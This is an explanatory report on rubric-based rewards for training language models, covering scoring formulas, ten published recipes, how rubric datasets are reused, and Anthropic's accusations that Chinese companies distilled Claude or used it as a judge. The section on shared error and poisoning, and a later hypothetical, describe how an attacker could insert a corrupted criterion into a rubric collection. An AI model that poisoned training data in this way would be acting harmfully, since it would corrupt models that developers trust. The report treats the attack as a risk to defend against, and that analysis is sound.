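# Rubric-based rewards and their dependence on frontier models

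## How rubric-based rewards work and where frontier models enter

Rubric-based rewards are a method for training language models on tasks whose answers no program can check. A rubric is a list of criteria for judging an answer, and each criterion usually carries a weight. During training, one model, the policy, writes answers, and another, the judge, decides which criteria each answer meets. A formula turns those decisions into a single number, the reward. Training then makes the policy more likely to produce the kinds of answers that score highly.

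Rubric-based training often requires tens of thousands of rubrics, and developers commonly have a frontier model write them. A frontier model is one of the most capable models of its time, usually closed and available only through its provider's paid service. Frontier models sometimes do the grading as well. If many developers rely on the same few models, each could become a single point of failure, where one fault affects policies that otherwise have little in common.

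### Why open-ended tasks need another kind of reward

In reinforcement learning, the policy tries an answer, receives a reward and shifts towards whatever scored well. The most dependable rewards come from mechanical checks, such as a unit test that runs the program the policy wrote or a script that compares its final number with the known one. Wolfe, in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, credits these verifiable rewards with much of the recent progress in reasoning, but they work only where a mechanical check exists. A question about drug dosing or a request for a cover letter has many good answers that share few words, and Wolfe notes that scoring an answer by its overlap with a reference text tracks human preferences poorly.

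The older remedy is a scalar reward model. People look at two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. Developers collect many of these comparisons and train a network to score the preferred answer higher. The network then rates any answer with a single number and gives no reason. Wolfe notes that the comparisons are expensive to gather, that the network can learn to reward length or formatting, and that developers have no single place to change a particular standard.

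Rubrics can be applied as broadly as a reward model, but they state the standard in words. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to educational measurement and defines a rubric as having criteria that are explicit, organized, separable and open to independent checking.

### From written principles to a rubric for every prompt

Written standards entered language-model training through work on harmful requests. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) drew up about ten general principles and had a model choose which of two answers better fitted a principle. They trained a reward model on those choices and on human labels for helpfulness. They used its scalar scores as the reward, so the principles reached the policy only in distilled form, as a number.

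Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) objected in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* that an instruction to choose the less harmful answer leaves the model to decide what counts as harm. They broke the desired behavior into yes-or-no propositions, such as that a refusal contains a short apology or that it criticizes the user's values. A grader model estimated the probability that each proposition was true of an answer. The reward was the score from an ordinary reward model plus a weighted sum of features built from those probabilities. Mean accuracy on the propositions rose from about 44% with the smallest grader they tried to about 94% with the largest.

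Mu and colleagues wrote rules for a few types of response. In July 2025 two papers moved to criteria specific to each prompt. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) describes checklists for 130,000 user instructions. An open-weight model, one that anyone can download and run, wrote the yes-or-no items, rated the importance of each from 0 to 100 and scored answers against them. Small programs checked items that language models judge badly, such as letter counts. The scores were used to label the better answer in each pair, and the policy then learned from the labeled pairs. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) instead used rubrics to score answers while the policy was training, with about 20,000 medical prompts and about as many scientific ones. They also showed that a verifiable reward is equivalent to a rubric with one criterion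 that a program can check.

### One training step

*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) describes the parts of a rubric-based training system, including the policy, a rubric generator (or rubric writer), an evaluator (or judge) and a rule for combining the scores.

A training step starts with a prompt. One prompt in Gunjal and colleagues' medical set describes a 65-kilogram man with severe acidosis and asks how much sodium bicarbonate he should receive in the first four hours. Some prompts come with a reference answer, a worked solution that guides the rubric writer. The reference answer here calculates a full correction of 780 milliequivalents but recommends about 150, because rapid overcorrection is dangerous.

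The rubric writer turns the prompt and the reference answer into criteria. Gunjal and colleagues asked for 7 to 20 self-contained items, each classified as essential, important, optional or a pitfall. The bicarbonate rubric gives 5 points for applying the dosing formula, 5 for recommending about 150 milliequivalents, 4 for explaining why the correction is only partial, and a total of 8 for three smaller items. It also has a pitfall of weight −1 for giving the full dose without mentioning the risk.

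The policy, which sees only the prompt, now writes a group of answers (16 in this case). The judge compares each answer with the rubric and returns a yes or no for every criterion. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses a separate judge call for each criterion, whereas *Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses a single call for all the verdicts.

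Then comes the score. Let w be a criterion's weight, and let g be 1 if the judge marks the criterion as met and 0 if not. The reward R is the share of the available weight that the answer earns:

R = Σ w·g / Σ w

Dividing by the total weight makes long and short rubrics comparable. Negative criteria need more care. With the −1 left as it stands, the weights of the bicarbonate rubric add up to 21, yet a faultless answer earns 22, for a score above 1. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this by paying out the size of a negative weight when the answer stays clear of the fault:

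R = [ Σ₊ w·g + Σ₋ |w|·(1 − g) ] / Σ |w|

Here Σ₊ runs over the criteria with positive weights, Σ₋ over those with negative weights, and the sum in the denominator over all criteria. The faultless answer now earns 23 points out of 23, and the score always lies between 0 and 1. Gunjal and colleagues instead reworded pitfalls positively in their experiments ("avoids misinformation") and gave them positive weights, although their published data keep the negative weights. In *V-Rubrics* (2026), a confirmed pitfall cancels all the credit from the positive criteria.

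A developer can also have the judge read the whole rubric and return one overall rating from 1 to 10, which the developer rescales to run from 0 to 1. Gunjal and colleagues call this implicit aggregation, in contrast to the explicit weighted sum. They describe fixed sums as offering more control but as potentially brittle, and implicit aggregation gave their strongest results overall. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark with criteria written by physicians, it beat a judge without any rubric by up to 31% in relative terms. With a single rating, however, nobody can see how the judge weighed the criteria against each other, and the outcome depends more on the judge.

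The step ends with the update. The usual algorithm is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). It converts each reward into an advantage, a measure of how far the answer stands above or below its group:

advantage = (R − group mean) / group standard deviation

The update raises the probability of every token (word or word fragment) in an answer with a positive advantage and lowers it in an answer with a negative one. A clipping rule limits how far the policy moves in one update, and a penalty usually keeps it close to a reference copy. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (November 2026) still combines weighted criteria, a model judge and GRPO in this way. It adds 0.0001 to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero.

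According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), an answer's advantage depends entirely on how it compares with other answers to the same prompt. A judge that adds the same bonus to every answer therefore changes nothing, but a bonus given to only some answers causes problems.

### How one bad criterion reverses the lesson

Suppose a rubric has three sound criteria, weighted 5, 3 and 2, and the policy has written two answers. Answer A meets the criteria weighted 5 and 2, and answer B meets those weighted 3 and 2. The rubric writer then adds a mistaken criterion, also weighted 5, that only B meets.

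| | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound criterion | 5 | met | not met |
| Sound criterion | 3 | not met | met |
| Sound criterion | 2 | met | met |
| Mistaken criterion | 5 | not met | met |
| Score without the mistake | | 7/10 = 0.70 | 5/10 = 0.50 |
| Advantage without the mistake | | +1 | −1 |
| Score with the mistake | | 7/15 = 0.47 | 10/15 = 0.67 |
| Advantage with the mistake | | −1 | +1 |

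Without the mistake, the group mean is 0.60 and each answer lies 0.10 away from it. *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) divides by the number of answers when computing the standard deviation, which makes it 0.10 as well, so A gets +1 and B gets −1. With the mistake, the mean falls to about 0.57 and each answer again lies 0.10 away, but A now gets −1 and B gets +1. The policy therefore learns to write more like the worse answer, as strongly as it would otherwise have learned to write like the better one.

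In a group of two answers, the size of the mistake hardly matters once it passes a threshold. A leads by 2 points on the sound criteria, so a mistaken criterion of weight 1 that favors the other answer would leave the advantages unchanged. At weight 2 the answers would tie, and the model would learn nothing from the prompt. Any greater weight would fully reverse the advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels out the size of the gap. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) criticizes this division for giving extra weight to prompts on which the answers barely differ in score, and proposes dropping it. The advantages in the example would then be +0.10 and −0.10, and the mistaken criterion would still reverse them.

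The same logic applies to any two answers in a larger group, though the numbers are less tidy. *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning* (Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues, 2026) expresses the difference between two answers' rewards as a sum over criteria. Each criterion contributes its share of the total weight multiplied by the difference between the two answers' scores on it. A bad criterion that every answer meets, or that none meets, therefore cannot change how the answers rank.

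A wrong verdict can do the same damage as a wrong criterion. If the judge mistakenly credits B with meeting the sound criterion of weight 5, B's score rises to 1.00 against A's 0.70, and the advantages flip again. However, a wrong verdict affects one answer and may not recur, while a bad criterion stays in the data and applies whenever training returns to that prompt.

Rubric criteria can be wrong by accident. Gunjal and colleagues include a chemistry question about how "immulcifiers" affect solubility, apparently a misspelling of "emulsifiers". The generated rubric awards 4 points for explaining how immulcifiers work, so an answer that objected to the word could lose those points.

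### Where a frontier model can enter

Frontier models can enter the process at four points. The earliest is the reference answer, which can come from a human expert or a stronger model, according to Scale AI's *Rubrics as Rewards*. In the bicarbonate example, an essential criterion took the figure of 150 milliequivalents from the reference answer, so an error in that figure would have become a 5-point error in the rubric.

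The more obvious ways for a frontier model to enter are through the rubric and the judge's verdicts. The fourth way is indirect, through training examples. *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) distinguishes methods that prompt an existing model for rubrics from methods that train a model specifically to write them. Such training needs example rubrics. Small judges can likewise be trained on a large judge's verdicts. If a frontier model supplied the examples, its tendencies may carry over into everything the smaller model later writes or grades, even though the later recipe doesn't include a frontier model.

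| Opening | When the calls happen | What the developer keeps if the service ends |
|---|---|---|
| Reference answer | Before training | The answers |
| Rubric | Usually before training, in some methods at every step | The rubrics written so far |
| Verdict | At every step | Nothing that can grade new answers |
| Training data for a smaller writer or judge | Before that model's training | The data and the smaller model |

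Bhattarai and colleagues point out that a developer pays for rubric writing once but for judging at every GRPO step. Each step of their run graded 32 answers to each of 64 prompts, which took 2,048 judge calls. It therefore makes sense to use an expensive model to write the rubrics and a cheaper one to apply them. They used a larger open-weight model to write and a smaller one to judge.

People can also sample rubrics written before training, delete bad items and reuse the same set later. But the policy changes during training and may develop faults that nobody foresaw. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) therefore adds new criteria during training, based on comparisons between pairs of answers. As *EvoRubrics* (2026) notes, this requires prompting a strong external model at each step, so the rubric writer must also remain available throughout training.

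### Shared error, poisoning and access

Developers depended on common graders before they used rubrics, because anyone can download a public scalar reward model. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* tested two well-known ones, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B and ArmoRM. Training against them raised the policy's score on one instruction-following benchmark from 78.1 to 82.0 and 83.5, but lowered it on a strict measure of another from 72.5 to 68.0 and 70.2. Other developers who train against either model use the same scoring function, with the same faults. Relying on a frontier model differs in three ways, one for each kind of dependence.

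**Shared error** is an unintentional mistake that recurs in separately trained policies because the same model, or family of models, supplied their rubrics or verdicts. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as the sum of the true reward, a bias and random noise. Noise tends to average out, and Bhattarai and colleagues show that independent errors of equal size shrink as the number of criteria grows. By their formula, criteria with weights of 5, 3 and 2 dampen noise about as well as 2.6 equally weighted ones. They add that correlated errors do not average out. The same reasoning applies across developers, because independent mistakes would affect their models in different ways, while shared mistakes would push all the models in the same direction.

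Developers who reuse the same reward model get exactly the same errors, because it gives the same text the same score for everyone. A frontier model writes a new rubric for each prompt under each developer's instructions, so its users share only a tendency towards certain mistakes. Only measurement can show how strong that tendency is. People can also read and correct a rubric's criteria, which they cannot do with a scalar score. But the same frontier model may write the reference answer, write the rubric and grade the result, in which case all three stages have the same blind spots.

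**Poisoning** is the deliberate corruption of training data, rubrics, judges or rewards so that the policy learns something its developers did not intend. To poison a public reward model, an attacker has to alter the file or the data behind it. A clean copy saved earlier is unaffected, and outsiders can test the same file the developer used. A hosted frontier model, by contrast, can change on the provider's side, where customers cannot examine its parameters. Rubric training also gives attackers more places to interfere, such as a published rubric collection or the judge's instructions. A corrupted verdict is harder to detect than an added criterion because it is only a yes or a no, while the criterion is text that people can read.

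**Access** is dependence on the service itself. Training stops or gets worse if the provider raises its prices, restricts certain uses, retires a model or suffers an outage, even if every rubric and verdict was sound. Live verdicts are fully exposed to this risk, while a downloaded reward model or a rubric already saved on the developer's disk carries little of it. An open-weight judge removes the risk but not the problem of shared error, since everyone who runs the same parameters gets the same tendencies.

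Checking a judge can also depend on access to frontier models. Mahmoud and colleagues tested their training judges against a reference panel of three frontier models from different companies that were not used in training. One of their measurements requires three frontier-model calls for each prompt-criterion pair at every checkpoint, which they describe as expensive and unavailable in many deployment settings.

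## Which models write and apply rubrics in published research

The ten published recipes for rubric-based training compared below rely on models from a few suppliers. An OpenAI model wrote the rubrics in half of them, and all ten trained at least one open-weight model from Alibaba's Qwen family.

### What the rubric writer works from

Methods for writing rubrics differ most in their source of information about what a good answer contains. Gunjal and colleagues took reference answers from existing collections of medical and scientific questions. They used GPT-4o to turn the medical answers into rubrics, and o3-mini, a smaller OpenAI reasoning model, to do the same for science. The resulting collections, RaR-Medicine and RaR-Science, are public.

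In *OpenRubrics*, Liu, Xu and colleagues gave GPT-4.1-Mini a prompt with a better and a worse answer and had it write criteria to explain the difference. For the science and medical prompts, two public scalar reward models, rather than people, ranked the answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite then compared each pair using the rubric, and the researchers kept only rubrics that led it to the recorded preference. They trained two small Qwen3 models on the remaining data, one to write rubrics and one to judge. Closed models took no part in training the policy, but they had produced the rubrics and verdicts from which the small models learned.

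In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (Weng, Hu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 wrote rubrics from only the prompt and a rough label for the type of task. Without a reference answer, the rubric can't inherit a reference's errors, but its criteria depend entirely on GPT-5's knowledge. The reward also includes an overall score that an open-weight judge gives each answer without using the rubric and, for some prompts, the results of small programs that check exact requirements such as length. With equal weights, the rubric supplies a third of the reward where such programs exist and half elsewhere. Its share grew during training because Weng and colleagues lowered the weight of the overall score.

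*InfiMed-ORBIT* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used an open-weight model, DeepSeek-R1, to write criteria for medical consultations. For each new consultation, it searched HealthBench for similar ones and gave DeepSeek-R1 the criteria that physicians had written for them. This produced 25,020 criteria from 2,082 medical dialogues. *RubricHub* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) instead combined several closed models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro.

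Some researchers use rubrics from human experts instead of having a model write them. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) used 402 prompts from AdvancedIF, a benchmark of complex instructions, training a policy on about 320 and keeping 81 for validation. The prompts had an average of 7.4 expert-curated criteria each. In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) trained on HealthBench's physician-written rubrics to study judging errors before testing their own method of revising rubrics. Gunjal and colleagues also trained one version of their policy on HealthBench's rubrics.

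### Ten recipes compared

| Recipe | Year | Rubric writer | What the writer worked from | Judge during training | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gunjal and colleagues, medicine | 2025 | GPT-4o (closed) | Reference answers from existing datasets | GPT-4o-mini (closed) | Qwen2.5-7B |
| Gunjal and colleagues, science | 2025 | o3-mini (closed) | Reference answers from existing datasets | GPT-4o-mini (closed) | Qwen2.5-7B |
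| Gunjal and colleagues, HealthBench version | 2025 | Physicians | Medical conversations | GPT-4o-mini (closed) | Qwen2.5-7B |
| *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models*, by Viswanathan and colleagues | 2025 | An open-weight model | Sample answers of mixed quality | The same open-weight model, plus programs | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
| Liu and colleagues | 2025 | GPT-4.1-Mini (closed), then a Qwen3 model trained on its rubrics | Pairs of better and worse answers | A Qwen3 model trained on Gemini's verdicts (open-weight) | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
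| Li and colleagues | 2026 | GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and others (closed models named) | A reference response to each question | gpt-oss-120B (open-weight) | Qwen3-4B and 14B |
| Wang and colleagues | 2026 | DeepSeek-R1-0528 (open-weight) | Physicians' criteria for similar cases | Qwen3-30B-A3B (open-weight) | Qwen3-4B-Instruct |
| Weng and colleagues | 2026 | GPT-5 (closed) | The prompt alone | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B (open-weight) | Four models, from 4 to about 30 billion parameters |
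| Rao and Callison-Burch | 2026 | Human experts | Complex instructions | Gemini 3 Flash (closed) | Qwen3-4B-Instruct |
| Fan and Yoon, HealthBench runs | 2026 | Physicians | Medical conversations | GPT-4o-mini or GPT-5.4-mini (closed) | Qwen3-8B |

The ten recipes in these rows were picked by hand, not found through a systematic search. Human-written rubrics were included deliberately. The selection favors recipes whose rubrics stay the same throughout training, so it leaves out DR Tulu, an 8-billion-parameter research model whose rubrics change as it learns. The proportions therefore can't be used to estimate shares for the whole field.

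A model wrote the rubrics in seven rows. Five of these rows used closed models, including at least one OpenAI model each. Two of the five come from Gunjal and colleagues, so the count by paper is four out of six. The five rows involve five different OpenAI models, which may not make the same mistakes, but a change in OpenAI's terms could affect anyone who wanted to write more rubrics in the same way. Closed models also aren't always frontier models. For example, o3-mini and GPT-4.1-Mini were cheaper models than the best OpenAI offered at the time.

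Of the ten judges, five are closed and five are open-weight. The closed ones are all small, inexpensive models with names like "mini" and "Flash". Rao and Callison-Burch paid about $12 for the judge over 50 training steps. With 32 prompts per step, eight answers per prompt and 7.4 criteria per answer, the $12 covered roughly 95,000 verdicts.

The three recipes in this group that use human-written rubrics still depend on closed models, because all three have closed judges. Two of them also take their rubrics from the same source, HealthBench, which OpenAI published, and the rubric writer in Wang and colleagues' recipe learned from HealthBench examples. A mistaken habit among HealthBench's physicians could therefore affect three of the ten recipes even if no model made an error.

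The policies trained with rubrics are even more alike than the models that write the rubrics. All are from the Qwen family except GLM-4.7-Flash, which Weng and colleagues trained alongside three Qwen-based models. If two Qwen-based policies trained on GPT-written rubrics show the same fault, it may come from the rubrics or from Qwen, and researchers have to compare each policy with the model it started from to tell which.

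Published recipes also over-represent small budgets. Gunjal and colleagues trained on a single machine with eight GPUs, and Wang and colleagues used eight for the policy and the judge together. Companies contributed to several of the papers, including Scale AI, China Telecom and the Chinese carmaker Li Auto, but the policies were still small. Frontier laboratories train much larger models, can use their own unreleased models to write and apply rubrics, and have commercial reasons to keep their recipes private, so the ten rows are weak evidence of what they do.

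### How RubricHub builds its rubrics

Li and colleagues' collection has the most elaborate rubric-writing process in the table. They gathered about 110,000 questions from public datasets. Medicine and science each supply 27.1% of the questions, instruction following 20.9%, writing 15.9% and chat the rest. Each question then goes through three stages.

1. **Drafting.** A model receives the question, a reference response and a set of principles, for example that each criterion should test one thing and rest on something visible in the answer. The reference response is there to keep the criteria concrete, since a writer that sees only the question may produce generic or invented ones. Several frontier models, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro among them, draft criteria in parallel.
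2. **Merging.** A model reads the question and all the drafts, combines overlapping criteria and settles conflicts. The result is a base rubric.
3. **Hardening.** The researchers select two answers that scored highly on the drafts. A model looks for qualities that make these answers exceptional and that the base rubric misses, and turns them into further criteria. A check that code is correct might become a demand that it handle edge cases within a certain running time. The final rubric is the base rubric plus these additions.

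Hardening the rubrics leaves strong models room to improve. If most answers met every criterion, their scores would barely differ and GRPO would have little to reinforce. Even Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, averages only about 0.6 out of 1 on the finished rubrics. The rubrics for writing and medicine average more than 30 criteria, above the maximum of 25 recommended in the drafting principles, probably because the third stage adds criteria to an already complete list.

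Li and colleagues present merging as a remedy for the blind spots of any single writer. In their comparison, adding it raised the trained policy's HealthBench score from 63.8 to 65.0. The gain is modest, and it doesn't measure whether the blind spots disappeared. Merging can keep a requirement that only one writer noticed, or drop a strange one that the others contradict. It offers little protection against a mistake that all the writers make, because their agreement would look like confirmation. The criteria from the third stage are added after merging, so they aren't compared with other writers' drafts.

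GPT-5.1 also wrote the about 30,000 example answers that the policies imitated before reinforcement learning. It wrote six candidates for each prompt, and the researchers kept the best one if its rubric score passed 0.6. The judge, gpt-oss-120B, is an open-weight model also from OpenAI. OpenAI's models therefore helped write the criteria, wrote the example answers and judged later answers against those criteria.

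Published figures for the size of RubricHub differ. Li and colleagues report about 110,000 pairs of questions and rubrics, while Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *GenRubric*, report training on 180,000 examples that RubricHub released. Adding all 30,000 example answers to the pairs gives only about 140,000. The public release may have grown after the paper, or it may count several records for one question, but the published figures are not enough to tell which.

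### How a fault travels from one dataset to the next

Some of RubricHub's science questions come from RaR-Science, whose questions come from three older collections. At least three later projects trained models on RubricHub.

| Work | What it takes | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Gunjal and colleagues | Questions and reference answers from older collections | RaR-Science, with rubrics by o3-mini |
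| Li and colleagues | Questions from RaR-Science and other sets | RubricHub, with new rubrics |
| Later projects | Rubrics from RubricHub | Policies and new rubric writers |

RubricHub reuses questions from RaR-Science, but Li and colleagues wrote new rubrics for them, so it could inherit flawed questions but not flawed criteria written by o3-mini. If a question with a garbled word, like the one about "immulcifiers", passed into RubricHub, GPT-5.1 and Gemini might both write criteria that treat the word as a real substance. Using several models to write the rubrics would not help, because they would all receive the same faulty question.

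Later methods reuse RubricHub's criteria, and each handles a faulty one differently. *RISE-RL* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3 policies on four of RubricHub's five areas. To find criteria that the policy keeps missing, it gives each one a priority equal to its weight multiplied by the number of answers that fail it. It then shows the policy the highest-priority criteria and has it try again. In a group of eight answers, a mistaken criterion of weight 5 that all eight fail gets a priority of 40, while a sound one of the same weight that two fail gets 10. Under ordinary GRPO, a criterion that every answer fails does no harm, but RISE-RL shows it to the policy as advice, and an answer that follows the advice can gain enough reward to enter training.

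*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) takes the reverse approach and makes criteria depend on each other. Its method, ProRubric, sorts each rubric into two to five groups and gives credit for a group only if an answer meets every criterion in it. This is meant to stop a policy from making up for a missed emergency referral by meeting easier criteria. The paper's policies trained directly on RubricHub's medical, writing and dialogue rubrics and on RaR-Science. Suppose a group has three sound criteria, weighted 5, 3 and 2, and a mistaken one weighted 1. A good answer that fails only the mistaken criterion loses 1 of 11 points under a weighted sum, but all 11 under ProRubric's rule. In practice, a model rewrites each group as a single description for the judge, and this rewriting might soften the mistake or preserve it.

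GenRubric extends RubricHub's influence the furthest because it trains new models to write rubrics. Chen and colleagues first trained Qwen3 models on the 180,000 RubricHub examples and on 27,000 more made by adapting RubricHub's method to code, finance, law and research. One bad criterion would have little effect among so many examples, but the new models could learn a habit that recurs in thousands of rubrics and apply it to questions that RubricHub never contained.

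A second training phase might not remove such a habit. The GenRubric model writes eight rubrics for a question, and a fixed model writes an answer guided by each. A rubric earns more reward when its answer also does well on the other rubrics. This favors broad rubrics over narrow ones, but all eight come from the same model, and if they share a mistaken criterion, the answers will tend to satisfy it and score well on one another's rubrics. Chen and colleagues also penalize redundant criteria and slightly favor those that separate the answers, but neither tests whether a criterion is right.

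Someone who deliberately altered the RubricHub file could spread the change by the same routes and choose which area to target. The medical part holds roughly 30,000 rubrics, and a script could insert the same criterion into all of them. Hou and colleagues trained a separate policy for each area, as did ProRubric, so the alteration would affect their medical policies but not their writing ones. GenRubric's rubric-writing models learned from all areas together and could carry the pattern into other areas. This case is hypothetical, and the actual chain of reuse is still short and partly in-house, since RISE-RL and RubricHub share an author and an employer, Li Auto.

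### Records and checks

To trace a fault in a criterion to its source, readers need to know which model wrote it. Gunjal and colleagues name one writer for each of their sets, so a pattern in the science rubrics points to o3-mini or to its reference answers. Weng and colleagues give the dated version of GPT-5 that they called, which lets others repeat the work for as long as OpenAI offers that version. They also plan to release their rubrics, scripts and validation logs, subject to internal approval and licenses.

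RubricHub's design makes it harder to trace criteria back to the models that proposed them. Li and colleagues define a rubric as a list of criteria with weights and grader settings, a format that does not record which model each criterion came from. Merging then blends the models' drafts. If researchers later found that Gemini 3 Pro had a systematic bias, they could not simply delete its criteria from such a rubric.

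Developers mostly check their data for things other than correctness. Li and colleagues removed items with abnormal lengths or broken formatting. ProRubric's validation step confirms that every criterion was assigned to exactly one group, so it keeps mistaken criteria too. *OpenRubrics* uses a stricter filter, which rejects any rubric that reverses a known preference. But a bad criterion can still pass if the sound ones outweigh it or if it repeats a bias in the preferences themselves.

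Filtering out easy criteria can raise the share of mistaken ones. Wang and colleagues tested versions of their data without the criteria that the untrained policy already met often. The strictest version kept 10,055 of the 25,020 criteria. If the full set had contained 100 mistaken criteria that no sensible answer meets, the filter would have kept all 100, and their share would have risen from 0.4% to 1%.

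Human review comes closer to testing whether a criterion belongs in a rubric, depending on what people are asked. Li and colleagues compared human and model verdicts on 940 criteria, which tests only whether a model judge applies a criterion as people would. Wang and colleagues had a physician assess the criteria themselves. The physician reviewed 686 criteria from 60 cases, chosen because the model judges disagreed about them, and rated 90.7% as clinically meaningful, leaving about 64 that were not.

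None of these checks would reveal a change made to a file after its release. To make such changes detectable, the publisher has to give each version a number and a checksum, a short code that is computed from the file and changes if its contents do, and later papers have to cite both. These identifiers would also show which RubricHub file contained 180,000 examples.

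## What is known about commercial training and dependence on model providers

Some evidence about how companies train commercial models comes from the providers whose models they use. In February 2026 Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of using Claude to grade answers against rubrics. Anthropic has an interest in the accusation because it competes with DeepSeek and says the episode supports its campaign for export controls on advanced chips.

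### What Anthropic saw and what it inferred

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. Anthropic attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to the three companies, of which DeepSeek accounted for over 150,000, or about 1%. Some of DeepSeek's requests were for reasoning on varied tasks, and some were for inoffensive versions of politically sensitive questions. Others were rubric-based grading tasks that, in Anthropic's words, "made Claude function as a reward model for reinforcement learning".

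Anthropic directly observed the number of exchanges and the rubrics in some of them, because the requests arrived on its own service. It inferred who sent them, but it expresses high confidence in that inference and says it used request metadata to trace them to specific researchers at DeepSeek.

The purpose of the grading also has to be inferred. A request to grade an answer looks the same whether the customer wants a reward, a filter for training data, examples for training a smaller judge or a test score for a finished model. A live training run would be easier to recognize, because the same prompt and rubric would arrive with a group of different answers, then again later with new ones. Anthropic didn't describe this pattern. It also didn't say how many of the 150,000 exchanges involved grading, who wrote the rubrics or whether any DeepSeek model was trained using the grades.

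DeepSeek is not known to have publicly answered the claim about grading. CNN asked all three companies for comment, according to the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3's *Anthropic acuză trei unicorni tech din China că au „distilat” ilegal capabilități*, which added that DeepSeek had not publicly answered a similar accusation from OpenAI. The Chinese government responded to a later, broader accusation. On September 8, 2026, the FBI and other US agencies said DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies were systematically mining American frontier models, according to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026). The next day, China's Ministry of Commerce called the US allegations groundless and said distillation was a common practice worldwide, according to Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*.

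In a disclosure to a congressional committee, quoted in Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*, OpenAI accused DeepSeek employees of writing code to collect outputs from American models for distillation. This makes Anthropic's claim that DeepSeek sent bulk requests to Claude more plausible, but it is not evidence about whether DeepSeek used Claude's verdicts as rewards.

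### Whether 150,000 exchanges could train a model

Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo 3, argued in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that DeepSeek's volume was tiny for language-model training. Lambert said the grading could have served a live reinforcement learning run but called this "extremely unlikely", because the access was so widely distributed. Lambert thought that a small team had probably done the work without much of DeepSeek's training organization knowing, and that it would have a negligible effect on the company's next model.

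Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange when estimating how many tokens the other two companies collected. At that rate, DeepSeek's exchanges would come to between 1.5 and 3.75 billion tokens, compared with 20 billion in one of Olmo 3's fine-tuning datasets. But tokens are the right measure only when a model imitates the text, and for rewards the relevant measure is the number of judge calls.

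*Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (Rezaei, Mahmoud and colleagues, 2026) describes two research runs at Scale AI. The medical run made five passes over 12,519 prompts, with 16 answers to each prompt per pass, and needed about 1.0 million judge calls. The science run needed 1.6 million. Even if all of DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges had been grading calls, they would have covered only about 15% of the medical run. They would have been enough for a smaller experiment such as Rao and Callison-Burch's, whose 50 steps needed roughly 95,000 verdicts. The volume therefore fits a trial much better than the training of a commercial model, unless DeepSeek used the verdicts to train its own judge or made many more calls that Anthropic missed.

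Lambert also noted that reinforcement learning makes distillation harder because the policy has to learn from answers it generates itself. Grading avoids this difficulty, so a company with strong training infrastructure could still find a competitor's model useful as a judge.

### Judging in later campaigns

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) attributes over 12.1 million exchanges in 14 days of July to DeepSeek, about 80 times the February figure. The increase weakens Lambert's point about scale but not the doubt about rewards, because Anthropic describes the traffic as an effort to collect Claude's reasoning.

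Anthropic says that two other Chinese companies did use Claude as a judge. Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, had it judge model outputs and score training data. In one project, Zhipu collected answers from another American company's leading model and used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade them. Xiaomi had Claude judge the quality of certain answers. Anthropic doesn't mention rubrics in either case or say that the judgments served as rewards. Most of Zhipu's exchanges with Claude during one ten-day period were for cleaning up copied reasoning.

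Anthropic attributes the largest campaign, over 151 million exchanges between May and July, to Alibaba, and says the company distilled Claude's reasoning into Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. Weng and colleagues used a Qwen3.5 model as their judge. If Anthropic is right, a developer who picks an open-weight judge to avoid depending on a closed provider may get one that learned partly from Claude. It is unknown how much this affects grading, because Anthropic doesn't specify which models in each Qwen series were affected, and a model can learn reasoning from Claude without learning its preferences between answers.

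### How a loss of access affects training

*Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Anthropic signaled in February that it had cut off the access points it knew of. Cutting off access stops developers from using a model as a live judge, but they can still use rubrics they have saved. Other restrictions mostly have the same effect.

| Restriction | Effect on rubrics already written | Effect on live judging |
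|---|---|---|
| Terms against training competitors | Still work, but the provider may object to their use | The provider can close the account |
| Regional ban | None | Stops |
| Rate limit | None | Slows or stalls training steps |
| Retirement of the model | None, though new rubrics must come from another model | Stops until another judge takes over |
| Unannounced change to the model | None | Standards may shift during a run |

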